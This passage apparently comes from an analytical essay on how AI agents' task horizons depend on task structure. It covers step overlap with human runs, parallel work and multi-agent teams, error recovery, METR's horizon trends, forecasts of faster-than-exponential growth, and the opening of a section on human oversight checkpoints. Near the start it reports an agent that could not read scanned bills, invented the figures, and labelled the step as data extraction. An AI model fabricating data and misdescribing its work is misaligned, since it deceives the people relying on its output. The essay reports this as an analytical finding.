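People and agents had 83.0% of these steps in common, and 99.8% of the matching steps came in the same order. People who worked without AI were about as similar to one another (84.0%). The smaller steps within these overlapped much less. Agents shared 34.9% of them with people who wrote programs to do the work, and only 7.1% with people who didn't. A person might make slides by dragging text and pictures around in PowerPoint, while an agent wrote a program that generated the whole file.

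This is good evidence that many office tasks share a sequence of broad stages, but the step names are a serious weakness. Task instructions often name the stages, and the agents' step names often just repeated the instructions, even when the agent had done something else. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it made up the numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. A description such as "extract the data from the bills" would match a step in a human run even though the agent had extracted nothing. The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, so a matching step didn't guarantee a correct result.

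When people complete steps in the same order, that doesn't prove the order is necessary either, because people who receive the same list of instructions may follow it from top to bottom even when they don't have to. Some of the order in these tasks must be necessary, though, because nobody can analyse figures they haven't obtained.

Lee's tool lists support the same conclusion, with less help from the instructions. On 58% of the tasks, pairs of successful runs had an average tool overlap above 0.6. Successful runs on most tasks therefore shared many tools, though they also differed in many. Lee says the listed tools may not be necessary.

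Nearly all software repair runs include a stage of finding the right file, though the details vary, and most failing agents get through it. Majgaonkar and colleagues compared agents' changes with a reference fix for each problem and found that 72% to 81% of failed attempts had changed the right files, depending on the agent and the test set. An agent that goes wrong while reading may therefore have found the right file but misunderstood it.

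Successful agents often didn't change exactly the same lines as the reference fix. In one case, Pylint, a code-checking program, was examining files its user had told it to ignore. An agent fixed this by changing how Pylint looked for files. The agent's fix worked, although it searched some folders unnecessarily and was slower than the reference fix.

### How much of a run was needed

If successful runs can differ so much in their details, some of what agents do must be unnecessary. Chung and colleagues' records give a rough idea of how much, because they count both an agent's actions on the screen and the number of times these changed the state of the task. The table gives averages over all runs, including failed ones:

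| Agent | Success rate | Actions on the screen | Changes of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 14.3 | 9.3 |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 83% | 19.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58% | 22.1 | 9.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37% | 35.0 | 14.0 |
| Fara-7B | 36% | 18.9 | 8.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34% | 28.3 | 10.4 |

The top three agents changed the state about equally often, but Claude took 1.5 actions per change and Qwen took 2.3. Some of the extra clicks and scrolling were probably unnecessary. Fara made the fewest state changes but failed most of the time, partly because it stopped before it had gathered enough information.

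Human runs can't serve as a standard for this either. On tasks that both completed, agents took 96.4% fewer actions than the freelancers. But a recorder that logs each typed phrase as one action will count a page typed by a person as many actions, while an agent can write the whole page in one. Most of the difference could come from how much work each action covers, so it doesn't mean that 96% of the human work was unnecessary.

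*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that doesn't depend on any particular agent. It is the smallest number of actions an ideal agent would need to complete the task. In the paper's example, buying headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, including a search, a price filter and the checkout.

Even the length of the shortest run can overstate how many steps are necessary. Suppose a task can be done in two ways, each taking eight actions, and they share only the final purchase. The shortest run has eight actions, but only the purchase is necessary. The minimum is therefore a poor measure of how closely a task resembles a chain of necessary steps, though it is a good measure of how much work the task requires.

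To test agents on longer tasks, the same study inserts extra subtasks that even an ideal agent can't skip, or joins several separate tasks into one. This is a sensible way to control length, but the researchers made the added parts necessary, so a drop in success on these tasks can't show whether tasks in ordinary work also grow longer by adding necessary steps.

A recent mathematical proof is a much larger example of the gap between how long finished work was and how long it needed to be. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the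 next day.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that both versions passed independent computer checks and prove exactly the same statements.

Rubinstein describes the short version as "a rewriting" of the original, so we can't conclude that more than 99% of the original steps were unnecessary. That would follow if Sernau's group had simply deleted lines until nothing more could go. But a rewrite can also replace a thousand similar arguments with one general argument, fit more into each line, or find a shorter route, and Rubinstein doesn't say how much each of these contributed. The group also posted a more readable edition with about 300,000 lines, four times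 as many as the compact one, so the number of lines depends heavily on how someone chooses to write the proof.

The two versions show that a step can be necessary to one proof without being necessary to the theorem. Deleting an intermediate result breaks any proof that uses it, but another proof of the same theorem may not use it.

Neither version shows how Claude and Alpöge found the proof. Finished proofs leave out failed attempts, so the search may have been far longer than one would guess from the 17 million lines, or parts of the text may have taken very little effort to produce. Sernau's group also started from a complete, correct proof. They probably found it much easier to write a short version because they knew which results mattered, which nobody knew during the original search. An agent may likewise need many steps to discover that a task could have been done in a few.

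## How much of a long task can run in parallel

An agent's log puts every step after the one before, but some steps may not have needed to wait. To find out which, we can draw the task as a dependency graph, with a node for each step and an arrow wherever one step needs another's result. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, describe such graphs with two numbers. Depth is the number of steps on the critical path, and breadth is the average number of steps that could happen at once:

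breadth = number of steps / depth

Their example question is whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. An agent has to look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company, and compare the two. It can look up Google at any time before the comparison, so the four steps have a depth of 3 and a breadth of 4/3. The login bug, with one patch instead of two, has nine steps and a depth of 6, so its breadth is 1.5.

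If all steps take equally long, breadth is also the greatest possible speed-up. However many agents worked on the bug fix, they could finish it at most 1.5 times as fast as one agent. A task whose steps must all happen in sequence has a breadth of 1, so extra agents can't speed it up.

### The limit on speed

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, states a similar limit in terms of time. Let s be the share of the work that must happen in sequence, and let N workers divide the rest equally:

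speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Suppose 20% of an eight-hour job, or 1.6 hours, is sequential. Sixteen workers can do the other 6.4 hours of work in 0.4 hours, so the job takes two hours, a speed-up of 4. Even with unlimited workers, the job would still take 1.6 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/0.2 = 5.

The real limit is often lower than Amdahl's law suggests, because the law assumes that the rest of the work can be split into any number of equal pieces without overhead. In the bug fix, three of the nine steps (finding the cause, testing and reporting) must run alone. If a third of the work is sequential, Amdahl's law gives a maximum speed-up of 3. The dependency graph allows only 1.5, because the other six steps can run only two at a time and a third agent would have nothing to do.

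An agent also has to notice which steps can overlap. *ParaCook* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a cook can chop vegetables while the water boils. GPT-5, planning for one to three cooks, completed 65% of the orders, while people completed all of them. In an abstract version that left out the details of moving around the kitchen, the best models' schedules took only 1% to 7% longer than the ideal. Those models could apparently work out a good schedule but often failed to turn it into correct actions.

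### Different parts and repeated attempts

Parallel agents can work on different parts of a task or separately attempt the same part, and which they do greatly affects the chance of success. If three agents each independently succeed 90% of the time, a job that needs a different part from each succeeds 73% of the time. If all three attempt the same part and a reliable test picks out a good result, that part succeeds 99.9% of the time. The votes in the million-move Towers of Hanoi run were repeated attempts at the same move.

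A broad task is therefore not safer than a deep one if all its steps are necessary, and it can even be more likely to finish late. *Critical Duration Index* (González-Cruz, Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a project with two parallel activities, each of which finishes on time half the time. Both finish on time, and so does the project, only a quarter of the time. With three such activities, the chance drops to an eighth. An early finish can make up for a late one when activities run in sequence, but a project with parallel activities has to wait for the slowest.

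### Teams of agents on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models, six benchmarks and five ways of organising the work:

- one agent working alone
- independent agents, whose answers the system joins together without comparing them
- a centralised team, in which a coordinator hands out work and combines the results
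- a decentralised team, in which the agents debate with one another
- a hybrid team, with a coordinator and some direct messages between the other agents

The table shows how often a single agent succeeded, and how much the success rate changed with the worst and best kinds of team:

| Benchmark | One agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
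| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%.

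Kim and colleagues explain the contrast between finance and Minecraft with examples from the runs. In financial analysis, one agent can follow regulatory news, another can read company filings, and a third can assess the effects on operations before a coordinator combines their findings. In Minecraft, one agent can make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third do the crafting.

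This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how divisible a task was while keeping everything else the same. The researchers' complexity score, which is meant to include how much steps depend on one another, is almost the same for finance (0.41) and PlanCraft (0.42). The benchmarks also differ in how well one agent does alone. Teams tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, as it did in PlanCraft. Single-agent success can't be the whole explanation, though, because teams gained little on BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, where single agents did no better than in finance.

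The token budget makes the results harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues say they gave teams and single agents the same total number of reasoning tokens, an average of 4,800 per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns and a hybrid team about 44, which would leave the team roughly 110 tokens per turn instead of 670. Some of the losses may therefore come from agents having too few tokens to reason with, as the paper suggests. An equal budget is a fair test for someone deciding how to use a fixed number of tokens, but it doesn't show what would happen if every extra agent came with its own budget.

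It's also unclear how equal the budgets were. Single agents had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as hybrid teams, but nearly the same success rate (46.6% versus 45.2%). Both results can be right only if the teams used far more tokens, perhaps because some of their messages didn't count toward the limit.

The study's 20-parameter equation for predicting success rates explained 37% of the variation in results that the researchers had held back from the fitting. A simpler equation, with only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36%, so measures of how the agents coordinated added very little. The full equation picked the best way of organising the agents in 87% of held-back cases, but these came from the same six benchmarks as the data used for fitting.

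The paper also reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures use the tokens in the records to estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. They don't measure how many more tasks failed. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53%.

The independent agents come closest to making parallel attempts at the same task. Outside finance, they never improved on a single agent by more than 1.7%. This is weak evidence against repeated attempts, because the system joined the answers without testing them or taking a vote, so it had no way to pick out a right answer from wrong ones.

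### Planning and repairing parallel steps

An agent that decides on one step at a time can't start later steps early, even if they are independent of the earlier ones. Otani and colleagues tested whether agents need to work this way. They gave four models about 3,000 questions to answer by calling tools, such as database or Wikipedia searches. In one condition, the agent chose each call after seeing the result of the last. In the other, it planned all the calls in advance and replanned only if a call failed.

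The researchers found no evidence that choosing calls one at a time was more accurate, whatever the depth or breadth of the question, and doing so used two to three times as many tokens. For questions like these, agents seem to wait for each result before planning the next call because of how people build them, not because the task requires it. However, each question was well defined and had a known solution, which is rarely true of an unfamiliar bug.

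Parallel calls also complicate repairs. If one of five calls fails, the agent has to work out which later steps relied on it. Repeating all five wastes work, but repeating too few leaves a wrong result in place. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) presents 10,626 test cases for this problem, with 14 kinds of error, such as missing calls, wrong arguments and dependencies that the plan left out. Some cases contain only a recent error, while in others an error has spread or new ones have occurred.

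The models completed about 89% to 95% of the tasks, but their average scores for handling errors were only 37 to 69 out of 100. Every model scored lowest on replanning, where the best score was 58. Replanning covers whether the model changed only what it needed to, fixed related faults, and finished without extra rounds. An agent that needs eight rounds for a task that could take four gets half marks on that last criterion.

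Errors that had spread over several rounds reduced task completion by less than 1.5 percentage points for every model. These tasks allow repair, and poor repair mostly adds time and effort instead of ending the attempt. This may be partly because Guan and colleagues added many of the errors themselves and used simulated tools, which can be called again without the harm that repeating a real payment might do.

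### Sixteen agents and one bug

A much larger project shows that the amount of parallel work can change while the goal stays the same. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns human-readable code into instructions a computer can run. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux for three processor families.

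The agents divided the work without a coordinator. Each agent claimed a piece by putting a small text file in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same piece, the second had to choose another. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could work on a different one. When the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small program to compile.

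Then the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It has many files, but the only test was whether the whole kernel worked. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes, so they were no more useful than one agent.

Carlini used GCC, an established compiler that could already build the kernel, to let different agents look for different bugs in different files. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled that selection correctly. If it didn't, the agent could narrow down the fault by switching some of those files back to GCC. If one file out of 1,000 was causing the failure, the agent could find it in about ten tests by halving the number of possible files each time.

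Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to test combinations. Late in the project, new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked, so Carlini added stricter tests.

Using GCC let the agents check whether Claude's compiler handled one part of the kernel correctly without first getting all the others right, much as the clicks in Simon's example let the burglar set each dial separately. Claude's compiler still had to handle every file correctly in the end, but the new test let agents work on the files at the same time.

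A task's structure therefore depends partly on the tests and tools available, and better ones can split one large problem into many smaller ones. GCC was an unusually good tool for this because it already did what the new compiler was meant to do. Someone building something new rarely has a finished version to swap parts with. Carlini didn't have a single agent do the whole project for comparison, so his account doesn't show how much time the team saved.

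### Networks of human projects

Human projects offer evidence about tasks that were not designed to test AI. In *Construction and evaluation framework for a real-life project database*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2015) began a public collection of real project plans, which has since grown to 133. The projects last from a few days to several years and range from construction to IT (Vanhoucke, 2023, *Empirical Projects*), though most involve construction.

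In *Project Regularity*, Batselier and Vanhoucke measure how sequential a project is with the serial/parallel indicator:

SP = (m − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of activities and m is the number in the longest chain. The indicator is 0 if all activities can run at once and 1 if they must all follow one another. A project counts as parallel if it scores below 0.4 and serial if it scores above 0.6. The login bug, with one patch, scores 5/8, or about 0.63, so it is only just serial.

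Most construction projects score between about 0.2 and 0.8, according to González-Cruz and colleagues. In a project with 100 activities, that means the longest chain has between 21 and 80 activities. If all activities took equally long, working in parallel could make the project at most about 4.8 times as fast as doing them one at a time with the shorter chain, and 1.25 times as fast with the longer one. So most of these projects combine sequential and parallel work, in widely varying proportions.

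Kosztyán (2026), in *Exploring network-level indicators for project analysis*, compared the 133 real plans with 240 artificial ones that researchers use to test scheduling methods. The real plans had a much lower order strength, the share of activity pairs that have a fixed order (1 minus flex, the measure from automated planning). They also had more parts with no connection between them. Average SP was almost the same in both groups, so the extra freedom in ordering didn't come with relatively shorter chains. Kosztyán gives only standardised averages, so we can compare the two groups but can't tell how much freedom a typical real project has.

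These networks record the order that planners chose, which the work doesn't always require. An arrow between two activities may mean only that both need the same crane. The plans also contain no loops, so they can't show how often people redo something. And they list work that somebody intends to do, so activities that run in parallel are usually all necessary, such as installing a building's wiring while others finish the roof.

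This helps explain why parallel projects often run late. González-Cruz and colleagues used only the planned duration and spare time of each activity to estimate how many paths in a project were long enough to delay it. A cattle barn project had only 27 activities but about five such paths, and it took 188 days instead of the planned 115. A government office building had 275 activities but only one such path, and it took 344 days instead of the planned 352. Across 108 projects, a formula based on the estimated number of paths explained about 80% of the variation in how long projects took relative to their plans.

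## What each structure predicts as models improve

An agent can improve by making fewer mistakes, noticing its mistakes more often, or gaining a new ability. How much longer a task it can then complete depends on how the task's steps rely on one another.

### The same improvement in different structures

Let ε be the chance of getting any one step wrong, independently of the others. For a chain, Proposition 1 of Sinha and colleagues gives the 50% horizon in steps:

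H = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε)

If ε is 1%, H is about 69 steps. The same formula works for tasks with alternatives or repair if we replace ε with f, the chance that a step stays wrong after everything the agent can do about it.

Suppose every step has two independent alternatives, and the agent can tell which one worked. A step then fails only if both alternatives fail:

f = ε² = 0.01%

The horizon is now 6,931 steps. Suppose instead that there are no alternatives, but the agent catches a share c of its errors and redoes each of those steps once:

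f = ε(1 − c) + ε²c

The first term covers errors the agent misses, and the second covers redone steps that go wrong again. If the agent catches nine errors in ten, f is 0.1% + 0.009% = 0.109%, and the horizon is about 636 steps.

Finally, suppose that every task contains one hard part, which the agent gets right with probability q, and that the rest is a chain. The chance of success over n steps is q(1 − ε)ⁿ, so:

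H = ln(0.5 / q) / ln(1 − ε)

With q at 60%, the horizon is only 18 steps. The table shows what happens in each structure when the error rate halves:

| Structure | Horizon at 1% error | Horizon at 0.5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 69 | 138 |
| Two alternatives for every step | 6,931 | 27,726 |
| Two alternatives for half the steps | 137 | 275 |
| Nine errors in ten caught, one retry | 636 | 1,326 |
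| One hard part (60%), then a chain | 18 | 36 |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon in every structure except one where every step has an alternative, in which the horizon grows more. If half the steps have no alternative, those steps cause nearly all the failures, and the extra growth disappears. So we can infer little about a task's structure from a steady doubling of horizons.

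The structures respond differently to other improvements. In the repair case, catching 95% of errors instead of 90% raises the horizon from 636 steps to 1,165, even if the agent slips just as often. Halving both the error rate and the share of missed errors raises it to 2,532, almost four times the original figure. In the task with a hard part, raising q from 60% to 80% lengthens the horizon from 18 steps to 47, a larger gain than from halving the error rate. If q is below 50%, the agent fails more often than not at any length, however rarely it slips.

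Real tasks don't all contain the same hard part, and longer tasks may contain harder parts. METR's logistic curve can describe this. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the horizon doubles whenever the agent's odds of success rise by a factor of about 1.8 at every task length. But a smaller gain is enough to double it in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

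### When the horizon becomes infinite

An agent that can return to an earlier mistake at any time behaves differently from one that gets a single retry. In the earlier model of getting back on course, an agent had a 5% chance of going off course at each step and succeeded if it was on course at the end. Let r be its chance per step of getting back. After n steps, the chance of success is:

S(n) = π + (1 − π)(1 − ε − r)ⁿ, where π = r / (r + ε)

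| Chance of getting back (r) | 50% horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14 |
| 2% | 17 |
| 4% | 24 |
| 4.9% | 44 |
| 5% or more | infinite |

A steady improvement in recovery therefore takes the 50% horizon from 14 steps to infinity. But the agent's success rate on very long tasks hardly changes around the point where the horizon becomes infinite, rising from 49.5% when r is 4.9% to 50.5% when r is 5.1%. The jump comes from using 50% as the threshold. The same agent's 80% horizon becomes infinite only when r reaches 20%.

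Irreversible errors make the horizon finite again. If r is 20% and one error in 50 is irreversible, the horizon is about 590 steps, and it rises to about 5,900 if only one in 500 is. Once an agent recovers well from ordinary errors, further progress depends almost entirely on making fewer irreversible ones.

### Far above and far below the horizon

Two agents with the same horizon can differ greatly on much longer or shorter tasks. On the Weibull curves that Hamilton fitted to METR's data, the chance of success at m times the 50% horizon is:

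S = 0.5^(m^κ)

The table compares a constant hazard rate (κ = 1) with the values Ord gives for typical AI agents (0.6) and for people (0.37).

| | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | 1/1,160 | 1/93,000 |

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 99% horizon would be 23 minutes with a constant hazard rate, 84 seconds with a κ of 0.6, and about one second with a κ of 0.37. The last figure is implausibly short for a competent agent. It probably reflects failures unrelated to task length, and extrapolation far beyond the tasks used to fit the curve.

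Success rates on tasks much longer than the horizon matter to anyone who can easily recognise a good result and so can rerun the agent until it produces one. At eight times the horizon, an agent with a 9% chance of success on each independent attempt needs about 11 attempts on average, while one with a 0.4% chance needs about 256. But if the same tasks fail every time, a 9% success rate means the agent can do about one task in eleven, and more attempts won't help with the others.

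### METR's figures from November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026 that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The new doubling time of about 110 days is much shorter than before. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But part of such a change can come from the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89.

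If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. To match that growth in a chain, the error rate per step would have to fall tenfold too. With two alternatives for every step, a 3.2-fold fall would be enough. With repair, it would be enough for the error rate and the share of missed errors each to fall about 3.2-fold. On METR's logistic curve, the odds of success would have to rise about sevenfold. Any of these changes could have produced the trend.

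The structures differ more in what they imply for tasks of a fixed length. If agents succeed 10% of the time at some length and their horizon then grows tenfold, a constant hazard rate predicts that their success rate at that length will rise to 80% within the year. A Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 predicts 56%, and the logistic curve predicts about 45%. METR's existing results fit the slower rises better, but a mixture of easy and hard chains would also produce a slow rise.

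The results were weaker where success is hard to judge. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent doing this kind of work gets little sign of whether it has gone wrong, so the repair view would predict weaker results.

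Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates an even larger gap. On software tasks whose results an agent can easily check, it puts the 50% horizon at around 20 times as long as on METR's suite. In the repair calculation, an agent with a 1% error rate would gain about that much by going from catching none of its errors to catching 96% of them, which seems possible with a good set of tests.

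But tasks that are easy to check are also easier to train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress in programming and mathematics, and notes that automatic checking makes these fields natural targets for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. Agents may therefore succeed on checkable tasks because they were trained more on them, rather than because they catch more errors along the way.

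Records of ordinary work give much shorter horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with METR's trend. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, he estimated that the trend would put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times the horizon for work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon for Google (about 9 minutes).

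Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks as written, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. That would make its 80% horizon 3.7 times shorter with a constant hazard rate, and about nine times shorter with a κ of 0.6. If 20% or more were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

Impossible tasks would also reduce the 50% horizon by less. Redwood Research estimates the gap between METR's suite and randomly selected tasks inside AI companies at only a factor of two or three. The two estimates use different data and methods, but they are compatible if many failures at work have causes other than length. Both would be hard to explain if every task were a chain with the same risk of failure per minute.

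### Whether horizons can grow faster than exponentially

Exponential growth means that every doubling of the horizon takes equally long. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass people at nearly all mental work. These predictions depend heavily on whether exponential growth continues. One parameter, d, sets how much harder each doubling is than the last. If d is 1, growth is exponential. If d is below 1, each doubling is easier than the last, and growth is faster than exponential (superexponential). If d is above 1, each doubling is harder, and growth is slower than exponential.

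To see how much this matters, suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. The time for n doublings is then:

months = 3.6 × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours and counts a working year as 2,000 hours:

| d | One working year | 100 working years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 18 months | 30 months | 45 months |
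| 1 | 22 months | 46 months | never |
| 1.08 | 28 months | 76 months | never |

The three paths are hard to tell apart for the first year and a half, but soon after that they lead to very different forecasts. With the model's default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 delays the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. In the group's earlier *Timelines Forecast* for AI 2027, forecasters were also unsure which kind of growth to expect. One gave exponential and superexponential growth 45% each, and another gave exponential 50% and superexponential 40%. Both gave slower growth 10%.

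The main argument for a d below 1 is that a sufficiently capable AI could have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If an AI could complete any task that people can, at least 80% of the time, its 80% horizon would be infinite because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate below 80%. To get there, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. This assumes that the risk of failure stops building up as tasks get longer, as it does for an agent that can always get back on course.

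Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suggests a reason the risk might level off. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide, because each action depends on all the earlier ones. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and people nearly always break up work that takes years, so there are few tasks that intrinsically take a year. If this were completely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others doing it.

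Cotra doubts that dividing a long project into smaller tasks would fully work. People on large projects benefit from an understanding of the whole that isn't in any task list, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. The necessary parts of a project also remain necessary after it is divided. If 25 parts must all be right, and agents get each one right 80% of the time with nobody checking, the project succeeds 0.4% of the time. Her argument therefore depends on reliable checking as well as clean division.

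The opposing argument is that any real system makes some errors it can't undo. If the chance of such an error never falls to zero, the chance of success must approach zero as tasks get longer, so the horizon is always finite. An exchange on the AI Futures Project's blog includes the argument that even a godlike superintelligence would have a finite horizon, though it might keep rising from 10 years to 100 and then 1,000. This view assumes that even agents that repair ordinary mistakes well face a small risk of irreversible error throughout every task.

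That is probably true, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because growth can be superexponential for a long time before it reaches a limit. If one error in 500 is irreversible for the agent that goes off course 5% of the time, then as its chance of getting back rises from 0% to 5%, 10% and 20%, its 50% horizon goes from 14 steps to 56, about 4,300 and about 5,900. The horizon rises sharply once recovery is common, then levels off when irreversible errors become the main problem. A forecaster who saw only the early growth could wrongly predict an infinite horizon, and one who assumed exponential growth could miss the sharp rise.

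The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. The people METR timed had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, so an AI that matched them would also have a finite horizon. An AI with an infinite horizon would have to succeed on long tasks that most skilled people failed, although some of those people may have failed only because they gave up.

METR found that exponential growth fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Some observers think the pattern has since changed for easily checked work. The Redwood Research essay describes progress on these tasks as "well into" the superexponential stage, as quoted in the summary *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*.

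According to the same summary, the essay predicts that the 50% horizon on such tasks will reach years by the end of 2026, while the 90% horizon will be only hours or days. With a constant hazard rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of one working year would have a 90% horizon of about 300 hours. If the 90% horizon were 20 hours instead, κ would be about 0.41, close to the human value. The 50% horizon can therefore grow much longer while the agent remains unreliable on jobs that take a few days.

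Faster research could also make horizons accelerate without any change in how hard each doubling is. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the findings of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By that summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. At twice the speed, a doubling that took seven months takes three and a half, even with d at exactly 1. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the acceleration came from faster research.

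The AI Futures model distinguishes easier doublings from faster research, because d applies to the progress each doubling requires, not directly to calendar time. The simplified table above holds the speed of research fixed. METR's chart plots horizons against release dates, so it can't separate the two effects by itself.

### Tests that could tell the structures apart

Researchers could lengthen tasks without making them harder by adding more of the same kind of work. Suppose an agent processes a batch of invoices correctly 80% of the time, and the researchers double the batch. If its failures are random slips that it never corrects, success should fall to 64%. If it fails because it lacks an ability that both halves require, success should stay near 80%. Success could also stay near 80% if the agent corrects its slips, but repeated runs of the original batch would distinguish these two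 cases.

Another test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without a reliable way to check its work. In the repair calculation, catching nine errors in ten makes the horizon about nine times as long. An agent that doesn't know how to do the hard part would gain much less, since a failed check wouldn't show it how. This would be a cleaner comparison than comparing METR's suite with easily checked software tasks, because those differ in other ways too.

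Tracking individual tasks across model generations would help show whether models improve by making fewer slips or by gaining new abilities. Fewer slips should raise success on a long task gradually, while a new ability should take it from almost never to almost always. Cotra's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that both matter. Of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, it solved four reliably, ten some of the time, and five never. With ten mixed results, the tasks don't divide simply into those the model can do and those it can't.

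Current measurements are too imprecise to estimate d. METR warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was then using. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. Nobody could tell from such estimates whether each doubling was taking 8% less time than the last.

The average doubling time is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%, because an error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor doesn't affect the trend. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long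 tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary skilled worker and could distort the trend.

Better data on long tasks will be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Testing a model with a 27-hour horizon at eight times that length would require 216-hour tasks, and two attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take almost 11 working years. Older agents are much cheaper to test this way, since an agent with a one-hour horizon would need only eight-hour tasks. Their results could show which curve is right far beyond the horizon, but applying them to newer agents means assuming that the shape of the curve hasn't changed.

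## Where each structure puts checkpoints for human oversight

A person supervising an agent can't read everything it does, so they have to decide when to look. At each checkpoint, they inspect the work and may stop it or send it back. Every check takes time, but if one comes too late, the agent may already have built hours of work on a mistake.

### Spacing checks in a chain

In a chain, a human check can go between any two consecutive steps, and every check covers necessary work. The best spacing then depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a mistake does.

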